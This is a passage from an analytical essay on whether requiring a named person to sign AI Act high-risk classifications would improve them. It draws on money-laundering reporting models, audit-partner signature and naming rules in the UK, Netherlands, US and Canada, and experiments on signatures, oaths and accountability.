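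Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report, to discourage the bank from filing needless ones. He also finds that the best fine falls as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates serious crimes harder, which makes the bank more likely to be fined, so a fine that used to be moderate becomes excessive. A signer's penalty could become excessive in the same way if an AI authority increased its inspections without lowering the penalty.

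The comparison with AI is imperfect because the high-risk duties are costly, so the company already has a reason not to rate systems high-risk unnecessarily. Personal sign-off can remove that restraint, because the signer faces the penalty for missing a high-risk system while the employer pays for the extra compliance work. An equivalent of Takáts's fee would have to affect the signer personally, perhaps through independent checks on a random sample of high ratings.

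The harm from overclassification also differs, because an unnecessary report about a transfer makes useful reports harder to find, while an unnecessary high-risk rating mostly imposes needless duties on one provider. However, an authority that used the ratings to decide what to inspect would lose information too.

More pressure does not always lead to worse reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

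### Naming the partner who led the audit

Audit theory is closer to personal sign-off because it deals with an individual who becomes publicly answerable for a firm's opinion. In *Engagement Partner Identification*, Carcello and Santore (2015) modelled what happens when a regulator requires the audit report to name the engagement partner, the person who leads the audit of a company's accounts.

The partner in their model chooses how many resources to put into the audit and whether to report aggressively, which roughly means approving accounts that a more cautious auditor would question. As long as aggressive reporting does not damage the partner's reputation, the partner does what is best for the firm. Once the report names the partner, the partner's interests diverge from the firm's. The partner gathers more evidence, so reports should become more accurate, but may also report more conservatively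 than the firm would like. The model therefore predicts both better discrimination and a threshold shift, with larger effects in larger firms.

Carcello and Santore conclude that naming partners is likely to leave them and their firms worse off and will not necessarily benefit society. When the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), published its naming rule in 2016, it objected to the conclusion about society because the model leaves out investors, who rely on the accounts and may gain from more accurate or more cautious reports. I think the objection is right and also applies to AI.

 

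The company also doesn't consider the effects on the people a CV-ranking tool scores, so a signer who is more cautious than the employer would like may still be closer to the right threshold.

In Takáts's model, a bank facing a high penalty reports everything, while in Carcello and Santore's, a partner facing exposure works harder. The threshold formula may explain the difference. Auditors usually have something to lose from either kind of mistake, since a partner who objects to sound accounts may lose the client. Exposure can then bring the two losses close enough for the evidence to affect the partner's decision. A bank that reports unnecessarily loses only the cost of filing the report.

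The extra evidence a signer gathers may not be useful, however. Some of those who commented on the PCAOB rule expected named partners to order procedures that contribute nothing to the audit opinion. DeKay and Asch (1998), in *Is the Defensive Use of Diagnostic Tests Good for Patients, or Bad?*, analysed a similar problem in medicine by adding the doctor's own liability to the threshold approach. A doctor may order a test because doing so reduces the risk of a successful lawsuit, even if the patient does not need the result.

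A signer could do the same with a legal opinion. Suppose that, for the officer who faces a large loss from either error, a standard law firm memo would cut *M* from 6 to 1 because the officer would no longer look careless. The expected loss from signing "low-risk" would drop from 1.2 to 0.2. The memo would be worth 1.0 to the officer, nearly as much as a perfect examination, although the officer would have learned nothing about the tool.

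### Pride, pay and indemnity

Many professionals would object that they try to get the answer right whatever the penalties. The formula can include this as an added loss for any mistake, in either direction. If the signer loses one unit of self-respect for being wrong, the value of a perfect examination to the heavily liable officer rises from 0.16 to 0.96, and that officer's threshold rises from 0.03 to 0.15. The officer would now do an examination that takes half a unit of effort. The pressured officer still would not, because the examination would be worth only 0.32. A modest amount of pride may therefore reduce excessive caution more than it offsets commercial pressure.

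Reputation depends on which mistakes other people see. Authorities look for missed high-risk systems, not for needless high ratings, so reputation outside the company mostly adds to *M*. Inside the company, a reputation for holding up launches adds to *F*.

The calculation also leaves out how the signer is selected. The employer chooses someone, and that person has to agree. A person with a career and a professional licence to lose will want more money to sign than someone with little at stake, so an employer that picks the cheapest volunteer may get a signer with a low *M* and little reason to check. A fixed allowance for the risk may persuade a better-qualified person to sign, but it does not change the threshold, because the signer keeps the money whichever rating they choose.

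Some signers may refuse difficult cases. The PCAOB considered whether named partners would avoid risky clients, or whether firms would charge more to cover insurance and possible damage to their reputation. It thought some reluctance could be useful if auditors stayed away from companies likely to misstate their accounts, but harmful if sound companies could not get a good audit. It also recognised that a company could use the published names to find an undemanding auditor. An AI provider that can choose among outside signers could likewise look for an undemanding one.

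Deng, Kim and Ye show in *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent* that a firm might even misassign partners deliberately. They assume that partners never shirk or lie, but that succeeding with a complex client may bring a named partner an outside job offer. The firm may then give complex clients to less suitable partners to avoid losing its best ones. If partners bid for clients themselves, they undercut one another at first, but total fees over the model's two periods still rise. Deliberate misassignment would be a concern for AI only if outsiders could see who signed and how the ratings turned out.

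Employers can also promise to pay the signer's penalties. If an indemnity covers 90% of the loss, *M* falls from 6 to 0.6. The officer who stood to lose substantially from either error then has the same incentives as the pressured officer, with a threshold of 0.89 and almost no reason to examine anything. For the heavily liable officer, the same indemnity raises the threshold from 0.03 to 0.25, which removes most of the excessive caution. But a perfect examination is then worth only 0.12, so this officer still has no reason to check. An indemnity cannot cover every loss, because an employer cannot restore a lost licence or reputation.

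### Relying on other people's work

The compliance officer who signs usually reads a file written by the product team, which may want a low rating. Suppose the file supports "low-risk" for 95% of the systems that really are low-risk, but also for 80% of those that are not. Reading a favourable file should then lower the officer's probability that the system is not low-risk only from 0.20 to about 0.17. Even a conscientious signer learns little from the file, and needs either to see the system or to hear from someone with no stake in the launch.

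Naming one person may also change how much colleagues check that person's work. Basu and Shekhar (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled an audit firm with two partners, one of whom may take over the other's client. A strategic partner will approve bad accounts if the client applies enough pressure. The partner who takes over can discover and report this, and the firm then fires the first partner.

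Suppose a new partner takes over after a colleague has issued a bad report. If investors do not know the partners' names, they cannot tell whether the new partner was responsible. The new partner then has a reason to expose the colleague, because the colleague's firing shows investors that someone else is now in charge. If names are public, investors already know that the new partner was not responsible, so the new partner has less to gain from exposing the colleague. Publishing names therefore gives each partner more reason to protect their own reputation, but less reason to fear exposure by the other.

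Either effect can be larger. Basu and Shekhar find that naming can reduce audit quality for clients of intermediate size. The largest clients can apply enough pressure to get a favourable report with or without names, and with the smallest clients there is too little to gain from exposing a colleague.

Lee and Levine (2020), in *Audit partner identification and audit quality*, reach a similar result for the firm as a whole. Naming partners gives each of them more reason to do good work, but the partnership may spend less on internal quality control, and overall quality can fall, depending on how strong external oversight is. A company that replaced a second reviewer with a signature would likewise give the signer more reason to be careful but weaken its internal checks.

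### Telling the hypotheses apart

The theories disagree about which effect will dominate, but each effect should produce a different pattern in the data. Counting the ratings that were too high and those that were too low can show whether signers are better at telling risk levels apart or are classifying defensively. Hours of work can't distinguish the two, because a defensive signer may spend them collecting legal opinions. A more useful measure is how often examinations changed the proposed rating, and whether they raised some ratings and lowered others.

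The table shows what each hypothesis predicts relative to the same company before sign-off. In the table, defensive classification means leaning towards "high-risk", the usual worry about liability, and rubber-stamping means accepting whatever rating colleagues propose.

| Hypothesis | Underclassification | Overclassification | Cost | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better discrimination | Falls | Falls, or at least does not rise | More spent on review, less on needless duties | Rises, and examinations change some ratings in each direction |
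| Defensive classification | Falls | Rises | More systems carry high-risk duties, some needlessly | May not rise, or goes into paperwork that protects the signer; ratings change mostly upwards |
| Rubber-stamping | Stays about the same, or rises if colleagues check less | Stays about the same | The signer's pay and the paperwork | Little or none, and the signer almost never changes a rating |

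## Experiments on signing and on being held accountable

Experiments can test some of these predictions because researchers can randomly assign who signs and often know the right answer to the task. But a sign-off rule combines three treatments that people often confuse and experimenters mostly study separately. The first is signing a statement, even if nobody will ever ask about it. The second is being identifiable, meaning that others know who made the judgement, which is possible without a signature. The third is expecting to justify the judgement to somebody, which is what psychologists usually mean by accountability.

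*What's in a Name? Initial Evidence of U.S. Audit Partner Identification* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) recounts how the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, explored in 2009 whether lead partners should sign audit reports personally, arguing that "the act of signing itself" has psychological effects. After years of opposition from accounting firms, it settled for a weaker rule. Partners still sign only the firm's name, and the firm identifies them on a separate form, which it can file up to 35 days later. A legislator who wanted someone to be accountable for a CV tool's risk rating would face a similar choice between requiring a signature and requiring a name on a form.

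### Signing at the top of the form

The best-known claim about signatures comes from *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu et al., 2012). The paper reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration before filling in a form than if they sign afterwards, supposedly because signing first makes them think about ethics before they have a chance to cheat.

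In one of their laboratory experiments, 101 students did a puzzle task for money and then reported their earnings and travel costs on a mock tax form. A third signed a declaration at the top, a third signed it at the bottom, and the rest saw no declaration. The signers declared that they had examined the return carefully and that, as far as they knew, it was accurate and complete. The researchers secretly knew how many puzzles each student had solved. Students who signed at the top claimed about one standard deviation less than those who signed at the bottom, a very large effect. A second experiment, with 60 students, found an effect about half that size.

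In a field experiment, 13,488 customers of a car insurer had to report their odometer readings. Customers who signed at the top reported driving an average of 26,098 miles since their previous report, compared with 23,671 for those who signed at the bottom. The researchers treated the higher figure as more honest, presumably because drivers can save money by reporting fewer miles.

Governments around the world tried to put the idea into practice. But *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) tested it in six new studies with 5,794 people and found no effect. Five of the seven researchers had also written the original paper. Participants rolled dice, solved anagrams or filled in the original tax form, some online and some in a laboratory. In the closest copy of the first experiment, with 1,235 people instead of 101, moving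 the signature changed cheating and expense claims by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. There was room for a reduction, since 56% of the comparison group cheated.

Kristal and colleagues also re-examined the insurance data and found that the two groups' average odometer readings differed by 15,342 miles before anyone signed the new form. That is more than six times the effect the original paper reported. Random assignment should have made the groups nearly equal, so it had probably failed or never happened. In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. *PNAS* retracted the original paper on 13 September 2021, as Mazar, who co-wrote it, records in *Living #100* (2023).

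The failed replications show that it doesn't matter where the signature goes, but they provide much less evidence on whether a signature is better than none. Two experiments found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing at all, but one of them comes from the retracted paper. In Guatemala, an extra signature prompt before a tax form did not increase tax collection. A US trial with a similar prompt reported that vendors declared higher median sales, but gave no further statistics. Kristal and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether signing is better than not signing, and the same caution is appropriate when drafting a sign-off rule.

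### Promises to be honest

Unlike a signature, an oath has the person promise something specific before acting. Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, ran by far the largest test. Forty-four expert researchers proposed and selected 21 oaths. Then 21,506 people in the UK and the US played an online game in which they could make money by evading tax. Each player took one of the oaths or none, so the groups averaged just under 1,000 people.

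Ten of the 21 oaths improved tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The best one nearly halved evasion, so evasion without an oath must have been under 20%. If none of the oaths worked, we would expect about one to appear to work by chance, so ten is strong evidence that some do.

The other eleven oaths had no clear effect, though experts had picked those too. Neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict which oaths would work best, although the experts did somewhat better. A lawyer who drafts an attestation for AI classifications would therefore be guessing whether its wording changes behaviour, but could test several versions first at little expense.

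However, these experiments all measure lying about facts that the participant knows. The students knew how many puzzles they had solved, and the players of the tax game knew what they owed. Someone who classifies an AI system often has to work out the answer from incomplete information and unclear rules, so an honest person can get it wrong even under oath.

The results therefore apply mainly to misclassification caused by self-interest, such as when a product manager knows that a tool ranks applicants but describes it as sorting them. Suppose, in the earlier example of 1,000 systems, that the providers of 20 of the 80 missed high-risk systems knew that theirs were high-risk. If an oath halved this dishonesty, ten more systems would be classified correctly with no added false alarms, and *d′* would rise from 1.90 to 2.03. That would be a real improvement at almost no cost, but the 60 honest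 mistakes would remain.

### A name or a signature

Blay, Gooden and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality*, tested the effect of naming auditors separately from the effect of having them sign. They used an experimental audit market, a laboratory game in which participants play roles such as auditor. They compared a market with neither requirement to markets that disclosed the auditor's identity or required the auditor's signature. Both requirements reduced misreporting, and adding the signature to disclosure reduced it further.

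This supports the PCAOB's original view that signing a form has an effect that being named on it does not. It is also compatible with the failed replications, since those changed where on the page people signed, whereas Blay and colleagues added a signature. The effects came from participants who were more sensitive to social norms, the shared expectations about how people should behave. If that holds outside the laboratory, signing will have the least effect on the people a regulator most wants to influence.

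Misreporting is again closer to dishonesty than to error. If the worry is that companies deliberately slant their classifications, the experiment gives a reason to ask for a signature as well as a name. It does not show whether signing would help someone understand the searchable CV database.

### Having to explain yourself

Accountability experiments are more relevant, because many of them do involve uncertain judgements, but their results also vary more. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers define accountability in terms of who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. Each of these can change the effect of accountability. Tetlock said in an interview with *The Atlantic* (Beck, 2017) that accountability virtually always influences decisions but does not always improve them.

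Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of the experiments, which most later work cites, found that accountability makes people think more carefully when they learn before seeing the evidence that they will have to explain themselves, they do not know what their audience thinks, and the audience is more interested in how they reached the judgement than in whether it turned out well.

People who know what their audience wants can save effort by agreeing with it. Without that knowledge, they have to prepare for objections from any side, which Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism". Timing matters because people who have already committed to an answer tend to look for ways to defend it.

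A compliance officer could easily lack all three conditions. If the product manager has announced a launch date, everyone knows which rating the company would like. The officer may first see the file after the team has proposed "not high-risk", and colleagues may have approved similar tools for years. If the officer is later judged only on whether the authority objected, nobody is judging how they reached the answer. The officer would be better placed if they knew, before opening the file, that they would have to explain their reasoning to an independent reviewer whose opinion they could not guess.

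Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, found this kind of conformity among staff from several advertising agencies who took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to, rather than the most accurate information. Account managers, researchers and creative staff may feel accountable to different people, and so may lawyers and engineers who classify the same AI system.

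Accountability can also make people think more without improving their judgment. Tetlock and Mellers list experiments in which accountable people became more defensive, stuck more firmly to failing decisions and gave more weight to nearly irrelevant information. Giving weight to such information is a particular danger with long compliance files. An officer who wants to show that they considered everything may let 30 pages on data security affect their view of whether the tool ranks applicants. Hall (2015), reviewing later research, also reports that accountability can weaken or strengthen cognitive biases.

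Tetlock and Mellers make the same distinction between threshold and discrimination for intelligence analysts who judge which countries are developing nuclear weapons. They add that a threshold shift can itself discourage careful work. Analysts who think the threshold merely follows political fashion may stop thinking carefully, since conforming is then the easiest way to get ahead. A compliance officer who believes that management will always want "high-risk" after a scandal and "low-risk" before a launch has the same reason not to think carefully.

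### Judging the method or the result

Process accountability holds people responsible for how they reach a decision, and outcome accountability holds them responsible for how it turns out. A sign-off rule could use either, with an authority checking whether the officer opened the tool and spoke to the engineers, or only whether the rating was correct.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that most laboratory research favours process accountability over outcome accountability. A frequently cited example is a 1996 experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, in which participants judged other people's attitudes and stated how likely they were to be right. Some expected an interview about how they had made their judgements, while others could earn a bonus for accuracy. Those expecting the interview gave better-calibrated probabilities, so the things they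 called 70% likely came closer to being true 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure without telling the player how to do it.

Patil and colleagues doubt that such results carry over to organisations. In most of the experiments, participants who had to defend their process did not know what the evaluator considered a good one, so they had to think about the problem from several sides. Companies tell employees what a good process is, often in a checklist, and employees can protect themselves by following it even when it is a poor guide. Being interviewed may also have made participants feel that the researchers valued their reasoning, which a bonus would not do, so some of the apparent benefit of process accountability could come from feeling respected.

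The results also depend on the task. Patil and colleagues cite experiments by de Langhe and co-authors in which outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but helped on tasks that required people to weigh everything together. Classification under the AI Act involves both kinds of work. Checking whether a tool appears in Annex III is mostly analytical, while deciding whether its output materially influences a hiring decision requires considering the whole system. Process accountability sometimes has no effect, as *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017) reports.

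### A ten-month test of accuracy

Nearly all of these experiments lasted a single session, but *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) followed 1,850 people through a forecasting tournament from August 2014 to June 2015. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a given date, and could update their answers until each question closed. Everyone in the main experiment first took a 90-minute course on forecasting methods.

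The researchers then randomly assigned people to be held accountable for accuracy, process or both. The outcome group received scores and rankings based only on accuracy. Half of the process group's score came from measured behaviour, such as how often they updated their forecasts, and half from how useful other trained forecasters found their written reasoning. For the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

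The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)², or 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, not by shading every answer towards caution, so a better score is evidence of better judgement.

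These are the scores for each group's averaged forecasts:

| Group | Mean Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| *Main experiment* | |
| Process accountability | 0.330 |
| Hybrid | 0.297 |
| Outcome accountability | 0.277 |
| *Separate comparison* | |
| No accountability | 0.411 |
| Outcome accountability | 0.282 |

Forecasters held accountable for outcomes did better than those held accountable for process, contrary to most of the laboratory research. The gap was small for individual forecasters, about 0.02 points. The two groups did about equally well on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that people accountable only for results were freer to try different strategies and learn which worked. They cite as a precedent a 1999 flight simulation experiment in which outcome accountability made pilots better at improvising when conditions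 changed.

The larger gap, between outcome accountability and none at all, is harder to interpret because, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, the two groups were not well matched. The group without accountability received no training and no feedback on its forecasts. Training seemed to make no difference when the researchers checked it separately. But people who find out they were wrong can improve even if nobody holds them responsible, so part of the gap may be due to feedback alone.

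This arrangement would be hard to copy for AI classification, mainly because signers would get too little feedback. The forecasters got an accuracy score about three times a month, and every question had a clear answer within the season. A compliance officer might sign 50 exemption claims and never find out whether any of them was wrong. Telling the officer that they are responsible for the result gives them a reason to worry but doesn't help them learn to classify more accurately. Checking a random sample later would provide some feedback, particularly if the authority also told signers when they had been right.

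The process group did write more persuasive explanations, which led readers to change their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, against 8.2% for the outcome group. Readers who changed their minds usually became more accurate, by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. So having to defend their method led people to write more useful explanations, but not to make better forecasts. The hybrid group was nearly as persuasive (9.9%), and its individual members were about as accurate as those in the outcome group. This gives some support for a sign-off rule that checks both the signer's reasoning and the answer, particularly since an authority that reviews an exempted system will rely on the written file.

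People can game an outcome score, however. Tetlock and Mellers warn that managers could raise their accuracy figures by taking on more easy questions. Likewise, a signer who wanted a good record could volunteer to sign off on spam filters and leave the CV tools to others.

### Auditors, regulators and judges

Most participants in accountability experiments are students. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* cites an earlier review in which 83% of the studies took place in a laboratory and 73% used mostly students. Accountability also had consistently larger effects on students than on professionals. Later researchers cite *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995) as evidence that accountability can make performance ratings more accurate, but its participants were 247 undergraduates. Accountability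 might improve an experienced compliance officer's accuracy less.

The regulatory study was designed to test professionals on a task closer to their work. Participants read 18 pieces of information about a bankrupt organisation. Nine of the pieces suggested that its chief executive was guilty of mismanagement, and the other nine suggested the opposite. Participants had limited time and could not take notes. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and justified their rating from memory.

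In the first two groups, 86 students and 77 professional regulators, some participants read in their instructions that someone would assess their judgement. The notice had no effect, apparently because many of them overlooked or disregarded it. The researchers then recruited 85 judges and other legal professionals and told some of them that they would have to explain themselves face to face to their peers and professors in the same workshop. These participants spent more time on the task, remembered more of the arguments correctly and made fewer factual mistakes, but they were no better at combining the arguments on both sides into a single line of reasoning.

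A routine sign-off form may resemble the first version more than the second. If regulators can miss a sentence about accountability in a short exercise, an officer can also miss one above a signature box, but a scheduled conversation with someone who will ask questions is harder to overlook.

The experiment measured mistakes in recalling the facts. It could not measure mistakes in the verdict, because there were nine pieces of evidence on each side and so no correct verdict. Remembering what the sales page promised should help an officer classify a CV tool, but an officer who remembers everything can still misread the exemption. Skill also mattered, since the students made twice as many factual mistakes as the professional regulators.

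Experiments with auditors suggest that accountability often makes professionals more cautious. Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* summarises several. Hoffman and Patton (1997) found that accountable auditors judged the risk of fraud more conservatively. DeZoort and co-authors (2006) found that accountable auditors were less likely to let a client skip a proposed correction to its accounts.

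A threshold shift would produce both results. They could also reflect better judgement if the auditors had been too lenient before, but to tell, we would need to know how often the fraud or the accounting error was real.

In an experiment by Tan and Kao (1999), accountability improved auditors' performance only when the auditors had both relevant knowledge and strong problem-solving ability. This fits the earlier point that a signature cannot supply missing expertise. It also suggests that whether to require a signature depends on who would sign. Requiring a junior product manager to answer for a classification may achieve nothing, but the same requirement could help someone who knows both the law and the software.

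### Stakes, repetition and delegation

Nobody in these experiments risked a lawsuit, a licence or a career, as a professional might. In the closest replication of the signing study, participants could earn at most $42. Under the threshold formula, moderate penalties can encourage examination, while large ones encourage people to rate everything high. Experiments with small stakes may therefore be testing accountability in the range where it works best.

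The signing and oath experiments also don't test repetition, because participants made their declaration only once, when it was new to them. A compliance officer may sign a similar form every week for years, and any effect of the act of signing itself could wear off. The forecasting tournament lasted long enough to show how people adapt, but its participants were volunteers who could leave if they lost interest. Among those who worked alone, 86% of the outcome group stayed to the end, compared with 78% of the process group, so the two groups were slightly less comparable at the end than at the start.

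Random assignment is essential for a fair comparison, but it also means the experiments can't show how much depends on who agrees to sign. A company chooses its signer, and it may pick someone who is careful or someone who rarely causes trouble.

Most important, participants in these experiments usually examined the evidence themselves, whereas the signer in a company often receives a summary from people who want a particular answer. The judges and lawyers who assessed the bankruptcy had a file that researchers had balanced, with nine items on each side, so they didn't have to wonder whether a colleague with a stake in the answer had left something out.

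## What happened when audit partners had to sign

Auditing involves the repetition, delegation and high stakes that the experiments lacked. Several countries have also changed the rules on who must sign an audit report or whose name the public can see, so researchers can compare the same companies' audits before and after the change.

These rules concern the engagement partner, who leads the audit but rarely decides everything alone. According to *Shareholder involvement* (2005), a report from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), a second, independent partner takes part in all significant judgements about a listed company, and difficult questions usually go to a panel of senior partners. The report's working party disagreed about personal signatures. Some members thought partners would be more diligent if they signed in their own names, while others thought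 a partner who signed for the firm already had just as much reason to get the opinion right.

### A signature in Europe, a form in America

British audit partners used to sign only the firm's name. They began signing their own names, on the firm's behalf, for financial years ending in April 2009 or later, after an EU directive required it. The Netherlands had introduced personal signatures at least two years earlier. The ICAEW working party wanted partners to answer publicly for their opinions without becoming easier to sue, so it recommended that firms' contracts with clients allow claims only against the firm.

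American audit firms have had to name the partner on a separate form, Form AP, since 31 January 2017. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, published the rule's text in its *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016). The engagement partner does not have to sign even this form, because any authorised partner or officer of the firm can certify it by typing their name. But each partner gets an identification number, and anyone can search the PCAOB's website for the other audits that partner has led. The American rule therefore makes a partner's track record public without requiring the partner's signature, which the British rule puts on the audit report itself.

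Each rule added only a name or a signature to a system that already set what auditors attest, what they must check and who inspects their work afterwards. Much less of that system exists for AI exemption claims, so a signature there would have less to support it but could also make a bigger difference.

### What researchers count instead of accuracy

An audit is accurate if the auditor approves sound accounts and objects to unsound ones. Outsiders usually cannot tell which accounts were unsound, so researchers use proxy measures, which are things they can count that should correlate with accuracy.

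The most common proxy is abnormal accruals. Suppose a company reports a profit of £10 million, of which £6 million has arrived as cash. The other £4 million is accruals, such as sales that customers have not yet paid for. If a statistical model predicts £1 million of accruals for a company of this kind, the remaining £3 million is abnormal. Researchers usually divide the abnormal amount by total assets, so a company with £100 million in assets would score 0.03. The £3 million might come from invented sales or from real sales to one large customer who pays in January.

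| Proxy measure | What it captures | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals | Accruals that a model of similar companies does not predict | An unusual but honest year looks like manipulation |
| Just meeting a target | Earnings that land on or barely above a benchmark, such as analysts' forecasts | Some companies really do just reach the target |
| Qualified reports | Reports in which the auditor states a reservation about the accounts | A rise could mean more accuracy or more caution |
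| Earnings informativeness | How strongly share prices respond to reported earnings | It depends on investors' beliefs, which other events also affect |
| Predicted misstatement | The chance of a false figure, estimated from the company's accounts | The accounts may contain no false figure |
| Timely loss recognition | How much faster bad news enters the accounts than good news | It measures caution, which may be excessive |
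| Restatements | Accounts that the company later corrects | Somebody has to discover the error first |

Restatements are the closest thing researchers have to a verified error, but they arrive late. In the data Cunningham and colleagues used, an average of 786 days passed between the start of a misstated period and the announcement of the correction. Researchers judging a new rule in its first year therefore have to use weaker measures.

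### Opposite results in Britain and the Netherlands

*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British audits from the year before the signature rule with those from its first year. Abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies just met an earnings target. Auditors qualified more reports, share prices responded more strongly to earnings, and audit fees rose.

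Something else might have changed between the two years, so Carcello and Li also compared the British companies with similar ones in the US and other European countries. This method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group under the new rule. The results still generally pointed to better audits. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimated fall in abnormal accruals of 0.041, from 2,104 observations. This is a surprisingly large effect for a signature, equal in the usual units to about 4% of a company's total assets, or nearly half the standard deviation among large US companies.

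Fees rose much less. In the SEC notice, the PCAOB reports an increase of $1,100, from $475,900 to $477,000, which was statistically significant after adjusting for differences between clients and auditors. An extra 0.2% would not pay for much additional checking, though partners may have taken more care without billing for it.

Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, also found improvements in the UK. From two years before the rule to two years after it, more analysts followed British companies, their forecasts of the companies' results became more accurate, and the analysts disagreed less. The comparison companies were in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners were already signing. Liu attributes the improvement only partly to better audits.

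The same kind of rule appears not to have improved audit quality in the Netherlands. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) compared Dutch audits before and after partners began signing, and also with British audits from the period when British partners did not yet sign. It found no substantial change on any of several measures. It also reported power tests, which estimate how likely a study is to detect an effect of a given size if it exists. These suggested that the study would probably have detected an effect big enough to matter economically, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the null result.

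### American gains that mostly disappeared

The first US results looked encouraging. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found better audit quality, higher fees and faster audits in the first year of Form AP. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* (Dao, Xu and Liu, 2019) linked the rule to lower abnormal accruals and a higher probability that auditors would find serious weaknesses in a company's internal controls. Both studies mainly compared the first year in which partners were named with earlier audits.

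Cunningham and colleagues began in the same way, using 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure. They too found lower abnormal accruals, a lower predicted chance of misstatement and higher fees. But auditors' opinions on internal controls seemed to get worse.

The researchers then looked for companies that the rule should not have affected. One group was large US companies that had already named their audit partner in recordings or transcripts of the annual shareholders' meeting (167 in 2016). If naming makes partners more careful, these partners should have been careful already, and only the others should have improved in 2017. Another group was companies whose auditors had reported in the seven months before the rule began.

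Once the changes in these groups were subtracted, only one of nine measures of audit quality, timely loss recognition, showed a statistically significant effect. Fees rose about 4% relative to the companies that had named their partners earlier, but not measurably relative to the other group or to British companies, a third comparison group.

The first comparison found no statistically significant change in abnormal accruals, but a small improvement remains possible. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. A fall half as large as the one reported for the UK would lie just outside that range.

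### Three ways of identifying a Canadian auditor

Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024), in *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, used three rules that Canada introduced for different groups of companies over ten years. From December 2008, auditors in Quebec had to put the engagement partner's permit number in the report. Form AP later applied to Canadian companies that were also listed in the US. A third rule put the partner's name in the audit reports of Canadian companies without a US listing.

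These rules allow better comparisons than the European ones, because auditors in Quebec and the rest of Canada otherwise worked under essentially the same regulations and economic conditions. For example, the researchers could compare Quebec companies with other Canadian companies through the financial crisis. The ten-year span also let them use restatements as a measure and check whether the permit number had any long-term effect.

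The researchers ran four tests, one for each of the three formats and one for the long-term effect, with eight measures in each. Three of the 32 results were significant, all favourable, which is weak evidence of any benefit. If identification had no effect, we would expect one or two significant results at the usual 5% threshold and about three at the looser 10% threshold, though perhaps not all in the same direction.

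A permit number does little to identify a partner publicly, since few investors would look it up. But printing the partner's name in the report did not produce a widespread improvement either.

### Why the studies disagree

Accounting firms had predicted that naming partners would do little, because partners already answered to internal reviewers, inspectors and the courts. In this view, accountability can improve someone's work only up to a limit, and American partners were close to it. British partners may have been further from it, since the UK does not allow class action lawsuits, in which many investors sue together.

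Existing pressure may partly explain the weak American results, but it cannot explain the whole pattern across countries. Blay and colleagues suggested that Dutch auditors might also have been highly accountable already, yet they had chosen the UK for comparison because its legal and accounting environment was similar to the Dutch one. Canadian auditors face less regulatory pressure than American ones, and identification had no clear effect on them either.

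The difference between signing and being named can't explain the differing results either, because Dutch partners also signed personally, without the large effect seen in the UK. The laboratory audit markets described earlier suggested that signing has an effect beyond that of being named, which would fit the results in the UK, where partners sign, and the small effect in the US, where they are only named.

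Timing may partly explain the British result. Other new requirements for audits and financial reports took effect at about the same time as the signature requirement, and Carcello and Li acknowledged that these might have driven the improvement. The comparison also spans the financial crisis. In a crisis, companies' profits and cash flows move unusually, which makes models of normal accruals less accurate, and auditors have more reason to qualify their reports whether or not they sign them. Comparison with foreign companies removes these influences only if the crisis affected those companies in the same way and their own countries made no relevant changes.

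The choice of comparison group is probably the biggest reason the studies disagree. In the US, the same rule seemed to improve audits when researchers compared one year with the next, but most of the improvement disappeared when they subtracted the change at other American companies. The Canadian study, which also used a comparison group from the same country, found little effect. Some of the British effect may be real, but an estimate from one country during a crisis is weak evidence that a signature alone would improve AI classifications.

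### More accurate or more cautious

Even if signing did cause the British changes, partners might only have lowered their threshold for qualifying a report. The number of qualified reports does not show how many of the extra reservations were justified.

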